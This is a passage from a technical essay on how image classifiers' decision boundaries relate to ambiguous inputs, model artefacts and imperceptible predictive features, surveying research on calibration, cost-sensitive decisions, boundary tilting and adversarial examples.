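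The conclusion is also only that the switch happens somewhere in the ambiguous region, not necessarily at the true tie or between the two expected classes. Between a 3 and a 5, the classifier might answer "8". Weiss and colleagues measured how often a network's two most probable classes were the two that an ambiguous image was meant to combine. The figure was 32% for digits and 14% for clothing in networks trained only on ordinary images, and 95% and 87% in networks whose training set also included ambiguous images. Part of the difference may come from the look of the generated images, which was new to the networks trained only on ordinary ones.

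### Who relies on the view

In active learning, an algorithm chooses which examples a person should label. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, proposed choosing the examples whose estimated probability of belonging to a category is closest to 50%, and called this uncertainty sampling. They tested it on news headlines in ten categories, such as stories about bonds. For each category, they trained a classifier on three headlines that belonged to it, added correct labels for the four headlines nearest to 50% and trained again, repeating this until they had 999 labelled headlines. In six of the ten categories, the final classifier was on average better than one trained on all 319,463 headlines, although Lewis and Gale suspected that their method made poor use of the full set. In some cases random selection needed 500 times as many labels to do equally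 well.

In a sense, the boundary does mark hard cases, as uncertainty sampling appears to assume, but they need to be hard for the classifier, not ambiguous in themselves. If a headline is truly 50:50, its label is random. The theoretical results that Lewis and Gale cite for very large savings assume labels without noise, which excludes ambiguous inputs. Weiss and colleagues therefore argue that active learning should give ambiguous inputs the lowest priority or leave them out. That goes too far, because many noisy labels around a true tie help to locate it. Still, 500-fold savings suggest that most headlines near the early boundaries were clear ones that the classifier had not yet learned to label.

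Rules that refer doubtful cases to a person rely on the view more directly. Suppose there are two classes, a wrong answer has a loss of 1, and asking a person, who then settles the case, has a loss of 0.3. The expected loss from answering with the more probable class is the probability of the other class, so asking is better when that probability is above 30%. If the model's probabilities are correct, the referred inputs are exactly those that count as ambiguous under the cut-off of 0.4. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) describes them as a band that extends out from the decision boundary, whose width depends on the chosen threshold.

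But a person may not be able to settle an ambiguous case. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a system that looks for cancer in ultrasound images. If an implant makes an image hard for the system to classify, an expert who recognises the implant can give a better answer. If the image doesn't contain enough information, the expert can't tell either, and the most useful output is a reliable probability, which the patient can consider when deciding on further tests. Here too, referral helps most when the input near the boundary is clear to someone else.

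Wei and colleagues rely on a stronger claim than either of these practices requires. They hypothesise that networks and people share perceptual boundaries, so people should also disagree about an image on a network's boundary. To find such images, they steer a diffusion model, a type of image generator, towards images for which the network gives two chosen digits equal probability. They use the generator to keep the images looking like handwriting. If the hypothesis is right, researchers can use a network to predict which images people will disagree about.

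### Single labels and long training

The derivation above assumes that each input comes with its whole distribution of labels, but in an ordinary training set, almost every image occurs once, with one label. If an unclear digit is labeled 3, it adds −log p_3 to the loss, a term that is lowest when the model gives 3 a probability of 100%. A network flexible enough to match the true probabilities everywhere is usually also flexible enough to give every training image's label a probability of 100%, even when the image is ambiguous. Flexibility can therefore undermine the argument when data are limited, although it helps when they are unlimited.

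*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a linear classifier with more parameters than training examples. The labels are noisy, but the classifier can represent the true probabilities. As training continues, its weights grow without limit, its probabilities approach 0 or 1, and its expected loss on new inputs tends to infinity. If training stops at the right moment instead, the model's probabilities approach the true ones as the training set grows. In the proof, the right moment depends on the true weights, so the result shows that a good stopping time exists but not how to find it.

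Larger weights alone don't move the boundary. In the bell-curve example, multiplying the correct score by ten leaves the tie at x = 0, but at x = 0.2 the model gives class 2 a probability of 98% when the true probability is 60%. Every input on that boundary is ambiguous, but most ambiguous inputs have a large output margin, so a search for low-confidence inputs would miss them.

Fitting noisy labels can also put the boundary in the wrong place. For one family of noisy-label problems with Gaussian inputs, Wu and colleagues prove that any linear classifier that fits all n training labels has an error rate above the Bayes error by at least an amount proportional to 1/√(log n). Halving that amount requires raising n to its fourth power, for example from a thousand examples to a trillion. Stopping training early avoids the problem with far fewer examples. These rates may not hold for deep networks,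 but a deep network that fits every label also has to shape its boundary around individual noisy labels.

### Models that cannot match the truth

A model may also be too limited to represent the true probabilities. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) consider this the normal situation. They prove that a model is still close to calibrated if no smooth adjustment of its outputs would lower its loss by much, and they think that well-trained deep networks plausibly meet this condition. About half of the inputs to which such a model assigns a probability of 50% would belong to each class.

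Calibration is not enough to support the view, as the earlier example of a calibrated model that gives 50% to every clear input shows. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) measures the shortfall for a model that gives 50% to two equally common inputs whose true probabilities for a class are 90% and 10%. The model's expected squared error is 0.25. None of this comes from miscalibration, 0.09 comes from chance in the labels, and the remaining 0.16, the grouping loss, comes from treating different inputs alike. Recalibration cannot reduce the 0.16 because it uses only the model's output, which is the same for both inputs, so both would receive the same new value.

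Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, estimated a lower bound for grouping loss and detected it in modern vision and language networks, notably on data that differed from the training data. But a large grouping loss doesn't prove that the boundary is misplaced. They also constructed a calibrated classifier whose probabilities are wrong everywhere but always on the correct side of 50%.

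### Unequal costs

Everything so far treats all errors as equally bad. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule, which is to predict the class with the lowest expected cost. Let missing a member of class 2 cost C_miss and a false alarm cost C_false, with correct answers free. If class 2 has probability q, answering "class 1" costs q·C_miss on average and answering "class 2" costs (1 − q)·C_false. The two are equal at

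q = C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If both kinds of error are equally bad, the decision threshold is a probability of 50%. In a credit-scoring example in the scikit-learn software guide *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, accepting a bad borrower costs five times as much as rejecting a good one. The lender should then treat applicants as bad once their probability of being bad reaches one in six.

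The same ratio moves the boundary between the bell curves from 0 to −0.80 when class 2 is the costly one to miss. The classifier now misses 3.6% of class 2 instead of 15.9%, but raises a false alarm on 42.3% of class 1. Its error rate rises from 15.9% to 22.9%, while its average cost falls from 0.48 to 0.30 (with a false alarm costing 1). At the new boundary, class 1 has a probability of 83%, which is well outside the ambiguous region under either earlier cut-off. If a miss were only twice as costly as a false alarm, the boundary would be at −0.35, which is still ambiguous under the looser cut-off.

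The effect on the boundary also depends on how one introduces the costs. Changing the threshold after training moves only the operating boundary, where the system's action changes, and the model's scores still tie at 0. Counting each class 2 example five times in the training loss moves the tie. The expected loss is then lowest when the model gives class 2 a probability of 5q/(1 + 4q), which is 50% when q is one in six. Both methods need accurate probabilities to put the boundary in the right place, as *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) stresses.

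### What a low error rate still guarantees

For an image classifier in ordinary use, several premises are false. Training images have single labels, real images occupy a tiny part of pixel space, and no network is right on every clear input. The premise that all errors count equally is the easiest to satisfy, since standard training doesn't weight the classes.

A weaker form of the separation argument still holds. When a classifier picks a class other than the most probable one, its chance of error at that input exceeds the minimum by the difference between the two classes' probabilities. At a clear input, that difference is more than 0.4. If the classifier's overall error rate exceeds the Bayes error by ε, the clear inputs it misjudges can therefore make up at most ε/0.4 of all inputs. The Bayes error is usually unknown, but ε cannot be larger than the error rate, so for a classifier with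 a 1% error rate, misjudged clear inputs make up at most 2.5% of all inputs.

An accurate classifier therefore cannot misclassify a large share of the clear examples that actually occur. But the error rate weights inputs by how often they occur. An image of a 3 whose pixels have been finely adjusted in a way no scanner would produce adds nothing to the error rate, so the boundary can pass close to any number of such images without making the classifier less accurate.

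## The view that the boundary is an artefact of the model

Where real inputs never occur, the position of the decision boundary depends on the network's architecture, initial weights and training procedure. According to the artefact view, most boundary points close to ordinary images are side effects of these factors. The network scores two classes equally there, although the input is unambiguous or could never occur.

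### An optimal boundary that is much too close

Take the task with the two bell curves and add a second coordinate, x2, which is 0 for every input that ever occurs. It could be a corner pixel that is black in every scan. The first coordinate, x1, follows the same two curves as before, so the Bayes-optimal rule is still to predict class 2 when x1 is above zero. Now consider a classifier that gives class 2 the probability

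1 / (1 + exp(−2(x1 + 10·x2))).

The classifier's boundary is the line x1 + 10·x2 = 0. The term 10·x2 is zero for every real input, so the classifier's probabilities equal the true ones. No classifier can have a lower error rate or expected loss.

The input (1, 0) lies at the centre of class 2, which has a probability of 88% there. A vertical boundary at x1 = 0 would be 1 away from this input. The tilted line is only 1/√(1² + 10²) away, or about 0.1, and its nearest point is roughly (0.99, −0.10). Moving to that point changes almost nothing but x2, the coordinate that carries no information. With a weight of 100 instead of 10, the distance falls to 0.01, again without reducing accuracy.

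The boundary crosses the real inputs only at (0, 0), which is a true tie, so it is correct for inputs that occur but arbitrary elsewhere. The point (0.99, −0.10) has no true label distribution, because it never occurs and so is never labelled. But anyone who knows that the corner pixel is irrelevant would see it as a clear member of class 2.

Training would not correct the tilt. Gradient descent changes each input weight in proportion to the input value it multiplies, so the weight on x2 keeps its initial value. Only an added term, such as a penalty on large weights, would shrink it.

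### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin (2016) proposed this mechanism to explain adversarial examples in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They measure the tilt of a linear boundary as its angle to the boundary of the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each input to the class whose average is closer. In the example, the nearest-centroid boundary is x1 = 0 and the tilt is 84°.

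Even if real data vary in every direction, the boundary can tilt with little effect on the classifications when the variation in one direction is very small. Tanay and Griffin calculate that, for normally distributed data whose variance in one direction is a millionth of that in another, tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the classifications.

They also showed how training can tilt the boundary. They made two classes of images whose left half was random noise and whose right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear support vector machine (SVM), which places a flat boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples, learned to ignore the noise. Moving an image to this boundary turned its right half grey, which a person would also place between the classes. Then they replaced 5% of the images with pure noise. An SVM allowed to misclassify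 some training examples kept nearly the same boundary, but the boundary of one required to fit them all tilted by 87°, and barely visible, noise-like changes were then enough to change its classification.

The boundary also tilted when Tanay and Griffin trained an SVM to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. As they relaxed the penalty that limits overfitting, the tilt grew from 4° to 83°, mostly along directions in which the digits vary little. Accuracy on new digits was highest at an intermediate tilt.

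Tanay and Griffin's SVM never tilted along directions with no variance, however, so it would not have produced the boundary in the worked example. An SVM's weights are a combination of its training images, so if those images are all black in one corner, the SVM puts no weight on that corner. But a network that starts from random weights can have weight there. Their analysis and experiments cover linear classifiers, so they only suggest that adversarial examples of deep networks arise from a non-linear form of tilting.

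### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, offer an account of the non-linear case. Natural images lie on or near a surface (a manifold) with far fewer dimensions than pixel space. This surface is like a horizontal sheet with photographs of ships and planes scattered over it. Shamir and colleagues argue that the boundary is roughly a second sheet that nearly coincides with the first, passing slightly below each ship and slightly above each plane, rather than the vertical walls one might expect between the ships and the planes.

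On their account, training first brings the boundary close to the image surface ("clinging") and then pushes shallow dimples into it to put each training image on the correct side. Shallow dimples are enough if the classifier's scores change steeply perpendicular to the surface, which makes such a boundary easy to learn. The smallest change that makes the classifier label a ship as a plane then moves the image perpendicular to the surface and across the boundary, into a region of images that don't look like planes and that no camera would produce.

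Shamir and colleagues watched this happen in two small networks, one trained on points along a line in a plane and the other on points in a flat sheet in three-dimensional space. Both boundaries first clung to the data and then dimpled. For photographs, they had to approximate the image surface with autoencoders. They then searched for adversarial examples in any direction, only along the surface, and only perpendicular to it. The table gives the average distances at which the searches succeeded. As a benchmark, the last column shows how many times farther the search along the surface would have to go if the classifier were locally linear and its steepest direction were random.

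| Images | Any direction | Perpendicular | Along the surface | Along ÷ any | Ratio for a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.01 | 1.05 | 3.68 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | 0.305 | 1.87 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 0.149 | 0.152 | 0.849 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

A search that can leave the surface reaches the boundary after a very small change, while one that stays on the surface has to go four to six times as far. The changes along the surface also looked meaningful. For example, a plane's wings became shorter as the image changed into a bird. This is evidence that the nearest boundary points lie off the data support.

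The results are weaker evidence that the boundary clings to the data. The CIFAR-10 surface has 128 dimensions out of 3,072, so even a random direction is almost perpendicular to it, and the measured ratio exceeds the random one only for CIFAR-10. The autoencoder's approximation of the surface is also rough, since its copies of CIFAR-10 images were on average 7.88 away from the originals, 26 times the distance to the boundary. The results do show that training doesn't flatten the scores along directions in which the data never vary, which is all the worked example requires.

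### How the distance changes during training

If training mainly moved the boundary towards ambiguous images, clear ones should end up farther from it. In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) used DeepFool to estimate how far MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images were from the boundary after every epoch (pass through the training data). Before training, the images were very close to the boundary. The average distance jumped after the first epoch, then declined, quickly at first and more slowly later, even when the error rate was hardly changing.

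The distance to the boundary fell by about the same amount for training and test images. Mickisch and colleagues doubt that overfitting explains this, because the distance fell while test error was still improving. They also don't attribute it to a lack of capacity, since the distance stayed much larger when the same architectures were trained adversarially. Misclassified images were closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, but the distance fell for correctly classified images too.

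Shamir and colleagues found a similar early decline on CIFAR-10, followed by fluctuation. Neither result shows on its own that the boundary lies off the support of the data as it moves closer to the images, and DeepFool gives only upper bounds on the distances. But greater accuracy clearly did not mean that ordinary images were farther from the boundary.

### A test with a known right answer

When a decision boundary lies close to a clear photograph, the network may have misplaced the boundary, or the true label distribution may have a tie there that people can't see. Nobody knows the true label distribution of real photographs, so Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, built image datasets for which they did know it.

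Richardson and Weiss fitted a statistical model, a mixture of factor analysers, to each class of real faces or MNIST digits. The model represents a class as a collection of flat, low-dimensional sheets in pixel space. Each sheet has an average image and a few directions of variation (ten for faces, six for digits), plus a little noise in every pixel. They then drew new training and test images from the models. They could compute the probability of any image under either class, and therefore the Bayes-optimal answer. They made 15 two-class tasks this way, including smiling versus not smiling and 0 versus 6. The images were somewhat blurry but realistic, and the optimal classifier was almost always right.

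They proved that this classifier is robust if all the sheets have equally strong variation and the same, very small amount of noise. It then picks the class of the nearest sheet. Let d be the smallest distance between sheets of different classes. An image on a sheet of its own class is at least d from every sheet of the other class, and a change of length ℓ alters its distance to any sheet by at most ℓ. The classifier's answer therefore cannot switch until ℓ reaches d/2, however many pixels the image has.

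Unequal noise can remove this protection. Suppose two classes are centred on 0, with standard deviations of 0.01 and 1. Their densities are equal at a distance of about 0.03 from 0, so a typical member of the narrow class is very close to a true tie. When Richardson and Weiss added a noisy component to each class of male and female faces, the average change that fooled the optimal classifier fell from 3.3 to 0.9. They judged changes of less than 1.5 to be almost invisible. A boundary can pass close to faces that look unambiguous without being an artefact, so only the datasets with equal noise can separate the two explanations.

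They trained convolutional neural networks (CNNs), linear SVMs and SVMs with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel on those datasets. The table shows the average change needed to alter a correct answer in five of the tasks.

| Task | Bayes-optimal | CNN | Linear SVM | RBF SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 3.14 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Eyeglasses | 3.89 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.39 |
| Heavy make-up | 3.07 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 2.36 |
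| 0 or 6 | 2.98 | 1.84 | 1.09 | 2.69 |
| 4 or 5 | 3.16 | 2.22 | 1.02 | 2.83 |

The CNN classified 98% to 100% of test images correctly in all 15 tasks, but its boundary was always closer to the images than the optimal one was, especially for faces. Wider and deeper networks did not help, and neither did training on up to a million images.

The CNN's boundary points near faces are not ambiguous under any reasonable threshold. If an image on its own class's sheet, 6 units from the nearest sheet of the other class, is moved 1 unit towards that sheet, its distances from the two sheets become 1 and 5. The log odds in favour of the original class are then roughly (5² − 1²)/(2σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, which gives 120,000 for σ = 0.01. A tie at such a point can only be an artefact of the model, so these points provide the cleanest available test of artefact against ambiguity.

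The RBF SVM shows that the training data did not force the boundary so close. Its score is a constant plus a weighted sum over training images, and each image's influence falls with its distance from the input. In the worked example, a step along x2 would reduce the influence of all training points by the same factor, so it would hardly affect which class wins. The SVM's boundary was better placed around typical images than the CNN's, but the SVM was less accurate. It scored 96% on smiling and 86% on brown hair, while the CNN scored 100% and 99%.

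The ranking of robustness was the same for real photographs, both of faces and of pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, although the RBF SVM was on average 7% less accurate than the CNN on CIFAR-10. However, the optimal boundary for real photographs is unknown. The classes in the synthetic tasks barely overlap, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a network places its boundary among ambiguous inputs.

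### When a misplaced boundary is possible

In *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, Petersen and Zech (2025) sort the possibilities by whether the classifier is Bayes-optimal and whether the data fill the input space. They consider the space filled if every input either can occur in the task or is nonsense to a person. They set aside exact ties and count an input as adversarial only if a person would judge that it still has a correct answer.

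| | Data fill the space | Data leave gaps |
|---|---|---|
| **Bayes-optimal** | No adversarial examples | Possible, but only off the support |
| **Not Bayes-optimal** | Possible on the support | Possible on and off the support |

The tilted line in the worked example is Bayes-optimal, but the data have gaps. Petersen and Zech use a very similar line to illustrate this case. Ordinary image classifiers are not Bayes-optimal and their data have enormous gaps, so theory does not restrict where their boundaries fall. Better accuracy would move a classifier up the table, but only data from the gaps, or some constraint on the model, would move it to the left or make the gaps harmless.

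### Memorised wrong labels

Some of the boundary that falls away from ambiguous inputs still lies among real ones. If a clear 3 is labelled 5 in the training set and the network fits that label, part of the boundary must separate that image from the clear 3s around it.

*How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) proves that a few wrong training labels can affect nearly every input. Suppose the data fall into 100 equally common clusters of radius ρ, each containing one class, and 1% of training labels are wrong at random. With about 76,000 training examples, there is a 95% chance that every cluster contains at least one wrong label. When every cluster does, a change of at most 2ρ to any input can make a classifier that fits all the labels misclassify it, whatever the architecture, because any two points in a cluster are at most 2ρ apart. This is less serious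 if ρ is large, since a change as wide as a whole cluster may be easy to see.

Theunissen, Mouton and Davel (2023), in *The Missing Margin*, gave 20% of the MNIST training images random wrong labels and trained networks until they fitted nearly all of the labels. The mislabelled images ended up very close to the boundary, and the correctly labelled ones were also closer to it than in networks trained on clean data. When they instead replaced 20% of the images with noise and kept the labels, the distance from the ordinary images to the boundary hardly changed. Results on CIFAR-10 were similar. Wrong labels on real images thus bring the boundary closer to other real images, while memorised noise far from the data mostly does not.

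Sanyal and colleagues found wrong labels in the standard MNIST and CIFAR-10 training sets too, but removing them was not enough to make networks robust. Experiments that use random label errors may also exaggerate the problem, since *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) reports that naturally occurring errors harmed robustness less than uniformly random ones. Memorised wrong labels are therefore one source of stray boundaries, but probably not the main one.

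### Errors on the data support

Small changes can also produce errors at inputs that could really occur, which is the main objection to explanations based on gaps in the data. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, demonstrated this with two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. Points at distance 1 from the centre belong to one class and points at distance 1.3 to the other, so no real input is ambiguous. A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million random test points. But a search confined to the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on it. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

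Part of the explanation is geometric. In high dimensions, almost all of a sphere's surface lies close to any equator, so even a small patch of errors is near most points. Gilmer and colleagues prove an upper limit on the average distance from a point to the nearest error, which depends only on the error rate and the number of dimensions. In 500 dimensions, this limit is about 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.23 for one error in ten million. If a classifier makes an appreciable number of errors on this task, they will be close to typical inputs whatever its architecture.

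The errors were still avoidable. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network whose boundary is always an ellipsoid. To separate the spheres perfectly, each of its 500 coefficients must lie between 0.59 and 1. After the network was trained on a million points, most coefficients were outside that range, but it again made no errors on 20 million random points. A random point spreads its length over all 500 axes, so the deviations average out. With 50 million training points, every coefficient was within the range. The boundary was misplaced because of limited data, not ambiguity, so this experiment counts against the claim that artefacts occur only off the support, but not against the artefact view itself.

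The evidence from real images is mixed, because researchers have to approximate the support. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) used generative models to search for adversarial examples on the support. It found some, but they were much harder to find than ordinary ones, and on handwritten letters and clothing they involved meaningful changes. Some of these changes may make an image truly ambiguous, in which case it is not an error for the classifier to change its answer. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports the opposite ranking. Attacks along the approximated support succeeded more often than attacks off it, in both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The two results need not contradict each other, because success rate and the length of the shortest change are different measures, and the methods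 of approximating the support also differ.

Proponents of the artefact view therefore cannot hold that a network's boundary is sound wherever real inputs occur. They must also accept that part of the boundary is not an artefact, since even the tilted line crosses the data at the true tie. A harder problem is that networks often misclassify adversarial examples made for another network, even when their architectures, initial weights and training images differ. Shamir and colleagues call this the main open problem for their model. Separate networks would be unlikely to share a stray boundary that depended only on the accidents of a single training run. They may share it because they have all learned something from the data, such as predictive patterns that people do not see.

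## The view that the boundary follows real patterns people do not see

Training favours any pattern in the pixels that helps predict the label, even one that people can't notice. A photograph that plainly shows a cat may therefore also contain faint evidence for another class. If the two kinds of evidence cancel out, equal scores for the two classes are correct, even though everyone sees a cat. On this view, many boundary points that look like mistakes are ambiguous because of evidence that people don't use.

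### One visible feature and a hundred faint ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which this happens. In a version with round numbers, the label is plus or minus with equal probability. One visible feature is also plus or minus and matches the label 90% of the time. Another 100 features are faint, each normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of +0.2 if the label is plus and −0.2 if it is minus. For a given label, all the features vary independently.

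The sign of a single faint feature matches the label only 58% of the time. But the sum S of all 100 has a mean of +20 or −20 and a standard deviation of 10, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time.

The log odds show how to combine the evidence. A visible plus contributes ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. A faint feature with value x contributes the logarithm of the ratio between the heights of its two bell curves at x, which is 0.4x. For an input whose visible feature is plus, therefore,

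log odds of plus = 2.20 + 0.4 S.

This is zero when S is about −5.5. An input with that S is equally likely to have either label under the true label distribution, so the Bayes-optimal boundary runs through it. A typical plus input has S = 20 and reaches the boundary if each faint feature falls by 0.255, which is about a quarter of its standard deviation and too little to make any single feature look unusual.

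For the tied input, someone who sees only the visible feature is 90% sure that the label is plus, someone who sees only the faint features is 90% sure that it is minus, and someone who sees everything is undecided. Each is right given the evidence they have. Over the whole task, about 1.2% of inputs are ambiguous on all the evidence (with the earlier cut-off of 0.4), but none are ambiguous on the visible feature alone.

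The best rule that uses all the features is right 98.8% of the time, compared with 90% for the visible feature alone, so more data would not lead a learner to drop the faint ones. But shifting every faint feature by 0.4 against the label gives them the distribution they would have under the other label, and the best rule's accuracy drops to 6.7%. Tsipras and colleagues prove a limit for such tasks, which here means that no rule with 98.8% accuracy on unshifted inputs can be more than 11% accurate under shifts of this size.

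The faint features carry information, unlike the extra coordinate in the tilted line example, but they can produce a tie only because the visible feature is sometimes wrong. If the visible feature matched the label 99% of the time, each faint feature would have to fall by 0.31 for a tie, and at 99.9% by 0.37. If it always matched, the faint features could never produce a tie.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

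Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether real photographs contain such patterns. They call a pattern a useful non-robust feature if it predicts the label but a small change to the image can reverse it. Their main experiment had four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, and alter the image slightly so that the network assigns it to that class. The length of the change was at most 0.5, with colour values running from 0 to 1.
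3. Label the altered image with the target class. To a person, the result looks like an ordinary cat with the label "deer".
4. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

If the alterations exploited only quirks of the first network, the new network should learn nothing useful from them. In the tilted-line example, a new classifier trained on the altered inputs would learn to rely on the second coordinate, which is zero in every real input.

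The table gives the new networks' accuracy on ordinary test images. Restricted ImageNet is a set of larger photographs of animals, divided into nine classes, and the changes to these images could have a length of up to 3.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, each class shifted to the next | 43.7% | 64.4% |

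Random guessing would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. The shifted classes are the harder test because the visible content is consistently misleading. Every image of a cat has the label "deer" and every image of a deer has the label "dog", so a network that learned from what people see would call an ordinary deer a dog. The new network classified 43.7% of the test images correctly and gave the shifted answer for 16.2%.

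The result for random targets is weaker evidence than it seems. A small alteration can make a cat image slightly more dog-like without making it look like a dog, and when labels are random, even that faint trace of visible content predicts the label. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear classifier on ten features that small changes cannot reverse and reached 23.5% accuracy from the random-target images. Training on the shifted images gave only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, so these traces do not explain the result for shifted images.

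Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the experiment on five medical datasets. The new networks reached 59% accuracy on tissue images, compared with 11% for guessing, and 82% on a pneumonia task, compared with 50%. The experiment used random targets, so leakage could account for part of this accuracy. It is less clear why people miss the patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* suggests that human eyesight may be too coarse or that people cannot take in patterns spread across a whole image.

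Ilyas and colleagues also did the reverse: they rebuilt the training images to keep only the patterns that an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on these images gave 48% accuracy when an attacker could change each test image by up to 0.25, compared with 4% after ordinary training on the original images. This result has held up less well. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with a stronger attack and found only 2% accuracy, compared with 62% for adversarial training itself. Removing the fragile patterns that one network uses evidently leaves other fragile patterns in the images.

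### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) replied by building adversarial examples that contain no such patterns. He trained ten more networks on CIFAR-10 and searched for changes that made the attacked network output the target class while the other ten still classified the image correctly. The attack succeeded on the attacked network 99% of the time, but the altered images almost never fooled a newly trained one.

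He then repeated the experiment with shifted classes. A network trained on his altered images gave the correct answer for only 2.8% of ordinary test images and the shifted answer for 70.8%. It had learned from the visible content, as a person would. With standard adversarial examples of the same size, the figures were 33.2% and 27.3%. Both sets used changes of length up to 2.5, five times the limit in the original experiment, so neither a small change nor a larger one is guaranteed to contain useful patterns.

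Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile patterns. Each image is black or white, with a little noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule withstands changes of 0.9 to every pixel. When a deep network was trained until it fitted nearly all the labels, changes of 0.01 altered its answer on almost every test image. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust, so the fragility came from memorising wrong labels.

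Nakkiran also objects to the definition of a useful feature, which counts any feature that correlates with the label. The tilted line's combination x1 + 10·x2 therefore qualifies, although x2 contributes nothing. He concludes that every dataset has non-robust features in this sense. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition admits such combinations. But they point out that a network trained on the shifted images could not have succeeded by using them, so the experiment supports their view better than the definition does.

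In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the Ilyas team accept Nakkiran's examples and explain that they never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to useful patterns. They claim that such patterns exist, so fixing a network's accidental errors would not make it robust. Nakkiran agrees that some adversarial examples come from useful patterns and others from accidental errors, and adds that the kind one finds depends on how one searches.

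Crawford and colleagues have since tried to separate changes that use real patterns from accidental ones. They compared how an attack affected one network and four others that differed only in their random starting weights, and counted a change as accidental if the others hardly responded. Small changes that succeeded were often accidental, while larger ones mostly used patterns that the networks shared. The boundary points nearest to an image may therefore be artefacts even when somewhat more distant ones follow real patterns. However, all five networks had the same architecture, so the method cannot distinguish patterns in the data from quirks of that architecture.

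### Whether the patterns count as evidence

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that a pattern is not real just because a classifier can learn from it. They tried four ways of training a network on images containing only the fragile patterns, including methods that use no labels, such as filling in missing parts of an image. They measured how well a simple classifier could use what each network had learned. In the worst of the four cases on CIFAR-10, it reached 31% of the accuracy obtained from ordinary images, compared with 79% for the robust patterns. They conclude that the fragile patterns are shortcuts for one kind of training. They may be right, but a shortcut that predicts the labels of new images is still evidence about those labels.

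Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, offer an explanation that is harder to reconcile with true ties. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions if the features overlap. The overlap does little harm when few features are active, but an attacker can slightly activate many unrelated features that together imitate a strong signal for the target class. A new network could learn from the altered images because they contain mixtures of useful features, but the tie would come from interference rather than balanced evidence for the two classes. Increasing the overlap in small models generally made them easier to fool, but Gorton and Lewis had no way to do this in full-sized networks.

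### The boundary is close where the data are informative

If boundaries follow predictive patterns, they should move when those patterns change in the training data. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) began with artificial data in 100 dimensions, where one direction determined the class and the rest were noise. In a trained network, the median distance to the boundary was 2.5 along the informative direction and 12.4 when the search was restricted to directions at right angles to it.

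Nobody knows which directions are informative in photographs, so the researchers split each image into frequencies, from low (broad changes in brightness) to high (fine detail). In MNIST and ImageNet networks, the boundary was close to the images along low frequencies and far from them along high ones. When the researchers swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained again, the distances largely swapped too, so the architecture alone could not have caused the pattern. The distances were more even in CIFAR-10 networks, which suggests that these networks also use fine detail.

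Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues then removed the high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training images. A network trained on the filtered images had a boundary far away in those directions, and its accuracy on the original test images was only about 3 points lower. This counts against the simplest form of the artefact view. The tilted line kept its arbitrary weight in a direction where the training data did not vary. The filtered images did not vary at all along the high frequencies, yet the boundary moved away in those directions. A network trained on the original images depended heavily on fine detail, even though that detail added little accuracy. It classified only 27% of the filtered images correctly.

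A boundary can follow a real pattern without passing through inputs that are equally likely to belong to either class. In another artificial dataset, each of two features was enough to determine the class. The classes differed by a small amount in the first feature and formed large alternating bands in the second. When the difference in the first feature was small enough, the network relied on the bands and almost ignored the first feature, although it was simpler. An input midway between two bands could lie on the boundary even though the first feature still determined its class.

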